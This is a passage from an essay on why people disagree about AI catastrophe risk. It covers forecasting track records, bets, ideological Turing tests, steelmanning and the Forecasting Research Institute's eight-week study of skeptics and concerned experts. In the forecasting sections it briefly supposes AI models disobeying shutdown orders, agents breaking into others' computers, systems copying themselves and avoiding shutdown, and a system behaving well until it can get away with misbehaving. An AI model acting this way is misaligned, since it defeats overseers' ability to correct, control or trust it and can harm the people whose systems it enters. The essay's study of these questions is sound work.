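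*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that many forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from non-experts'. One guess is that forecasters choose a date about 20 years off because it is near enough to interest an audience but too far off to embarrass them soon. People who honestly don't know might also choose 20 years because it is a round number. In either case, listeners have reason to give little weight to a forecast of "about 20 years" that comes without an argument.

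### Errors in both directions

Some more recent forecasts can now be checked. *AI 2027*, the scenario of rapid automation mentioned earlier, came out in April 2025. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of its authors, graded its predictions in February 2026 and updated the grades that July. They found that events were moving more slowly than the scenario had predicted. They had a reason to grade their own work generously, so an unfavorable grade is more credible.

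This result partly supports the complaint that people who fear AI expect too much of it too soon. The scenario's authors had said that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later, so a scenario built around 2027 will tend to run ahead of their median forecasts. All its predictions also depend on the same assumed pace of research, so if that pace is too fast, most of them will be early together. One scenario can't show that people who fear AI generally make this mistake.

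It also doesn't fit the charge that people exaggerate AI's progress for money. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his shares for refusing.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was underestimating AI progress. Someone who thinks experts are complacent can cite that finding, but the panel includes both people who worry about AI and people who don't, so its median doesn't measure skeptics' judgment. The experts may also have been unaware of recent work rather than biased.

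The two results don't conflict. If a panel expected a score of 50, a scenario implied 80 and the result was 65, the panel would be too low and the scenario too high by the same amount. The panel's forecasts are hard to explain if AI forecasts are all hype, as is *AI 2027* if people always underestimate AI. To find out whether people who fear AI more tend to overestimate its progress, someone would have to sort the individual panelists by p(doom) and compare the size and direction of their errors in forecasting the same scores.

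### What short-term scores leave open

Even a forecaster with an excellent record of predicting benchmark results may be a poor judge of catastrophic risk. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions wasn't associated with any particular view of long-term risk. One can see why by splitting p(doom) into the chance that someone builds extremely powerful AI and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe.

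Suppose Ana thinks there is a 90 percent chance that powerful AI will be built and a 2 percent chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it is. Her p(doom) is the product of the two, 1.8 percent. Ben's estimates are 60 percent and 40 percent, so his p(doom) is 24 percent. Then AI improves faster than Ben expected, and they raise their estimates of the chance of powerful AI to 95 percent and 80 percent. Ana predicted progress better, but her p(doom) is now 1.9 percent and Ben's is 32 percent. Their p(doom) estimates are further apart than before, and benchmark scores don't help resolve their main disagreement, which is about whether people could control such a system.

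Ana and Ben would learn more from forecasting how AI systems behave. Each could predict how often next year's models will disobey an order to shut down in an outside evaluator's test, or how many companies will report that their agents broke into someone else's computers. Ben should expect higher numbers. If his forecasts were too high several years in a row, he would have reason to lower his 40 percent, though not all the way to Ana's 2 percent, because a future system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to get away with misbehaving.

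### Bets and market positions

People sometimes challenge an opponent to bet, on the theory that anyone who believes a claim will risk money on it. Bets on extinction are difficult because nobody could collect if it happened. In 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by having Caplan, the optimist, pay Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by the start of 2030.

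Suppose someone certain to be alive in 2030 would give up at most $129 then to get $100 now. He should accept Caplan's terms only if he puts humanity's chance of surviving until 2030 below 129/200, or about 65 percent. But the terms amount to a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, and many people who don't fear AI borrow at higher rates. We can therefore infer little about Yudkowsky's p(doom) from the bet unless we know how much he wanted the money early. With only $100 involved, either man might also have accepted for the pleasure of making a point.

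Larger stakes would be better evidence that the bettors are sincere, but they wouldn't show who is right. If the chance of extinction by 2030 were 30 percent, Caplan would still have a 70 percent chance of winning his bet, so a win would be weak evidence that the danger had been small. Refusing to bet is also weak evidence of insincerity, because some people dislike gambling or can't afford to lose.

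Financial markets combine the positions of people with far more at stake. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish pointed out that anyone who expects either enormous wealth or extinction soon has less reason to save. If many investors expected either, long-term interest rates would have to rise to persuade people to lend. Rates were low, so Chow and his colleagues concluded that investors as a whole did not expect AI to transform or end the world within about 30 years. Investors may have been wrong, as the experts who underestimated progress were. A sharp rise in rates also wouldn't show whether investors expected wealth or extinction, since both would push rates up.

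An individual's investments are just as ambiguous. An engineer who sells her shares in an AI company may have lost faith in it, or she may be spreading her risk. A critic who calls AI a bubble could bet on the shares to fall, but even if he is right, he could run out of money before the bubble bursts. A better way to test whether these people mean what they say is to offer them a bet on next year's scores or on the number of security incidents, where whichever side is right can collect.

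## Ideological Turing tests, steelmanning and joint research by opponents

People who have accused each other of bias may find it hard to agree on anything, including a bet. In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, Kennedy and Pronin (2008) found that the more participants disagreed with someone, the more biased they thought that person was. Participants also dealt more aggressively with people who disagreed with them, and perceived bias statistically explained this link. The suspected causes of bias can include self-interest, emotion, party loyalty and rigid ideology, according to Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*.

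Since a correlation could have other causes, such as a bad temper, Kennedy and Pronin also ran experiments in which they prompted people to see an adversary as biased. Those people responded more aggressively. *Why do disagreements spiral into anger?* quotes their further finding that aggressive responses made the people who gave them look more biased and less worthy of cooperation. Kennedy and Pronin call this a "bias-perception conflict spiral." For example, Ana decides, perhaps correctly, that Ben fears AI only because his friends do, so she stops answering his arguments and mocks him. Ben takes the mockery as proof that she is biased and mocks her back, so neither learns anything about AI.

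Politely explaining a bias to someone may not help either. In one study in *I AM Being Fair*, researchers led participants to favor people they liked, and the participants still said liking had not influenced them. In another, researchers explained this bias to participants and asked them to correct for it. The participants failed to, despite strong hints about what the researchers wanted.

### Caplan's test

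Opponents can instead test whether they understand each other, without diagnosing anyone. In 2011 the economist Paul Krugman said that liberals like him could explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. Bryan Caplan, the libertarian economist who later bet against Yudkowsky, replied on the website Econlib (2011) that people could measure this with an ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to state an opposing view so well that judges take them for someone who holds it.

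Caplan offered to join a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Whoever fooled more voters would win, and Caplan was willing to bet on himself. A voter guessing at random would pick the impostor one time in six, so if about ten of 60 liberal voters picked Caplan, he would have been indistinguishable from the real liberals. If 50 did, he would have failed badly.

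Caplan warned that a fair test has to compare people in the same field. His readers pointed out that some people also have an advantage because they used to hold the opposing view or belong to a minority that constantly hears the majority's arguments. A safety researcher who trained in an ordinary computer science department has probably heard the case against AI risk more often than her old colleagues have heard the case for it. If she passed and they failed, that might be weak evidence that she is more open-minded.

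Passing the test shows that a person understands a view. Caplan also called it "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom", and he argued that a position is less likely to be correct if people who can explain it correctly still reject it. That follows only if those people weigh arguments fairly. A tobacco company's lawyer might have been able to write the case against smoking well enough to convince doctors that he was one of them, and still have been biased and wrong. People on both sides of a dispute can also pass, even though both sides can't be right.

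Failing an ideological Turing test doesn't establish that someone is biased, because they may only be ignorant. But it does weaken any accusation of bias they make, since someone who can't say what Yudkowsky believes is in a poor position to explain why he believes it.

### What happened when people took the test

The law professor Ilya Somin, another libertarian, soon tried to write like a liberal. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he reports that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. But they already knew his real views, so they were wary. He also thought he had used too little aggressive rhetoric, which suggests that a person can fail the test because of tone rather than arguments.

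For *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 from each side of three disputes, over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people, who were not told the writers' views, then rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7. An imitation passed if people who held the view rated it at least as highly as the average genuine reason.

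About 54 percent of the imitations passed on vaccines, 65 percent on Brexit and 71 percent on veganism, with little difference between the two sides of each dispute. Some genuine reasons would also have fallen below the average, so even a perfect mimic wouldn't have passed every time. The researchers also made the task easier by rewriting reasons in the first person and removing insults, such as one writer's description of an imagined opponent of vaccines as "one of those idiots" who expect to become magnetic.

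The comparison with genuine reasons was essential because the vegans had judges who were harder to please. Non-vegans gave even other non-vegans' reasons an average of only 4.5, while vegans gave other vegans' reasons a 6. When Brand and colleagues instead counted an imitation as passing only if judges agreed with it outright, non-vegans passed 71 percent of the time and vegans only 32 percent, which made vegans seem to understand their opponents much less well.

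People who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents. Under the stricter standard, 70 percent of those who passed on veganism rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 percent of those who failed. Under the fairer standard, most of this difference disappeared (58 versus 56 percent). Brand and colleagues also expected people to do better if they often read about the topic or discussed it with opponents, but found no sign of this. So an AI researcher can't assume that she understands the other side just because she has argued about p(doom) for years.

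American partisans did even better in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. The researchers asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to their party, but told a randomly chosen half to pretend they belonged to the other one. They promised a bonus to writers who convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans, paid for correct guesses, then tried to tell the real statements from the fake ones and did no better than chance. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates.

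A computer model identified about 70 percent of the statements correctly, so the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed. One reader of the study objected that anybody can write a paragraph, and that Turing's test depends on the judges being able to ask questions. Caplan's version also included an hour of questioning, which would probably have exposed more of the fakes. The researchers also mention that Mike Yeomans found people were bad at pretending to support or oppose President Obama's health care law, so success seems to depend on the topic or the task.

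No one seems to have published an ideological Turing test on AI risk. LessWrong is a forum where people argue about AI constantly, and its list of posts titled *Ideological Turing Tests* includes a trial on vegetarianism. A trial on AI would need separate judges for each kind of skeptic. Emily Bender and Marc Andreessen both reject the case for AI catastrophe, but Bender's admirers would not mistake a convincing imitation of Andreessen for her writing.

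### Steelmanning and its critics

Steelmanning means stating the strongest version of an opposing argument before answering it. This can conflict with passing an ideological Turing test, because the strongest version of an argument may not be the one the opponent believes.

Rob Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that people should usually try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests rather than steelman each other. He says that what someone believes is a factual question, and that a person who replaces the belief with a more plausible one gets the answer wrong. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views." Yudkowsky said that steelmanning usually produces a weaker argument than the original.

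For example, a skeptic who finds it absurd that an AI would turn on its makers might try to be generous to Yudkowsky by answering what she considers his best argument, that terrorists could misuse AI. She could reply that companies can screen their customers. Her reply might be sound, but Yudkowsky's main worry is that the developers themselves couldn't control a superintelligent machine, and screening customers wouldn't address that.

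Zack Davis defends steelmanning in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). He usually wants to learn about the world rather than about other people's opinions of it. If he can repair a flawed criticism of his ideas, the repaired version may reveal a weakness that he would have missed by rebutting the original. He admits that he couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think learning how is worth the time. But he would ask an opponent to restate his view if he suspected them of caring more about winning than about the truth. He also accepts that some people make an argument worse when they think they are improving it.

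Which exercise is better depends on the goal. Someone deciding how dangerous AI is should look for the best arguments on each side, whoever made them. Someone who wants to accuse Yudkowsky of bias has to start with what he believes, because the accusation is meant to explain why he holds a view and can't do that if he doesn't hold it.

Public figures have occasionally tried steelmanning in front of an audience. Liv Boeree shared an "anti-debate" on whether governments should regulate advanced AI, between Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and the policy writer Dean Ball. After some ordinary debate, each had to steelman the other's view and attack his own arguments, and then they looked for common ground. Such efforts can hurt a person's reputation. Stafford's *The costs of being open-minded* describes experiments by Hussein and Wheeler (2024) in which American adults mostly thought less of people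 who took steps to learn about an opposing view.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents go further and do research together. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. Holloway (2025) writes in *Using Adversarial Collaboration Research Theory to Advance Teamwork and Innovation* that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the idea in the late 1990s.

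In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a joint study with opponents in the AI-risk debate to find out why participants in its 2022 tournament had disagreed so widely. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), later published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, describes the study. The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts on relevant subjects. It recruited 11 concerned experts through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

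For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

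| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

At the start, the concerned group put the odds of catastrophe about 333 times as high as the skeptics did. By the end, the ratio had fallen only to about 208. Some of this change did not come from the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

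### Looking for questions that would change minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Most of these were due to have answers by 2030. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code, Eve puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 3 percent and thinks there is a 15 percent chance that a certain kind of cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would stay at 3 percent whether or not the attack happened, so the question is not a crux for her.

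A better crux for a skeptic whose estimate is 1 percent might be an event that she thinks has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 3.4 percent if it happened and lower it to 0.4 percent if it didn't. Even a good crux may therefore leave a skeptic far from the concerned group's 20 percent.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the skeptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations would move them. A no would reassure the concerned, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent. A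 reader of the institute's summary complained that one criterion for a yes was much harder to meet than the others, because the best models run on specialized hardware. If so, a no should reassure the concerned less.

The two groups mostly wanted to know different things, so answering one group's questions would often do little to persuade the other. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Many familiar topics, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, were poor cruxes for both groups.

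### Where the two groups still differed

Both groups expected AI to become highly capable. The skeptics' median estimate was a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the concerned group's was 88 percent. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450.

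The skeptics and the concerned were also much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The skeptics gave a median of 30 percent and the concerned 40 percent. Some skeptics didn't find their own estimates for 2100 reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The remaining disagreements were about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that threatened people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died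 out. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did.

### What the small movement rules out

Ignorance of the other side's arguments is a poor explanation for the disagreement between the skeptics and the concerned participants. If either group had held its view only because it hadn't heard those arguments, 80 hours should have changed its members' minds. The institute also found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, although it didn't test this with blind judges as Caplan proposed. Ignorance might still explain some of the doubt among the machine learning researchers in Field's survey, many of whom barely knew the basic terms of AI safety.

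The result doesn't show that either group was biased. An argument should change someone's mind only if they haven't already taken it into account, and many of the participants probably knew the main arguments before they began. The groups' starting points also work like different priors, and Little proved that a wish can have the same effect on a person's beliefs as a prior.

However, both groups did learn that well-informed people still disagreed with them after weeks of discussion. If each group had given the other's opinion a tenth of the weight in a geometric average of their starting odds, the skeptics would have ended at about 0.18 percent and the concerned at about 16 percent. Both moved less than that. They may have had good reasons to trust their own judgment so much more than their opponents', or they may have had the blind spot Pronin and her colleagues described.

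Loyalty to a group could also have kept people from changing their views. One of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks participants would mainly see such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. But people who simply followed their peers would have found the question just as informative.

The sample was small. The organizers also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so anyone the usual arguments had already moved toward the middle was unlikely to take part. Members of the public might be easier to persuade. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters who expected very powerful AI this century. How they responded over 80 hours is a poor guide to what would change the mind of a skeptic who thinks such AI is impossible, or of one like Andreessen, who is eager for it.
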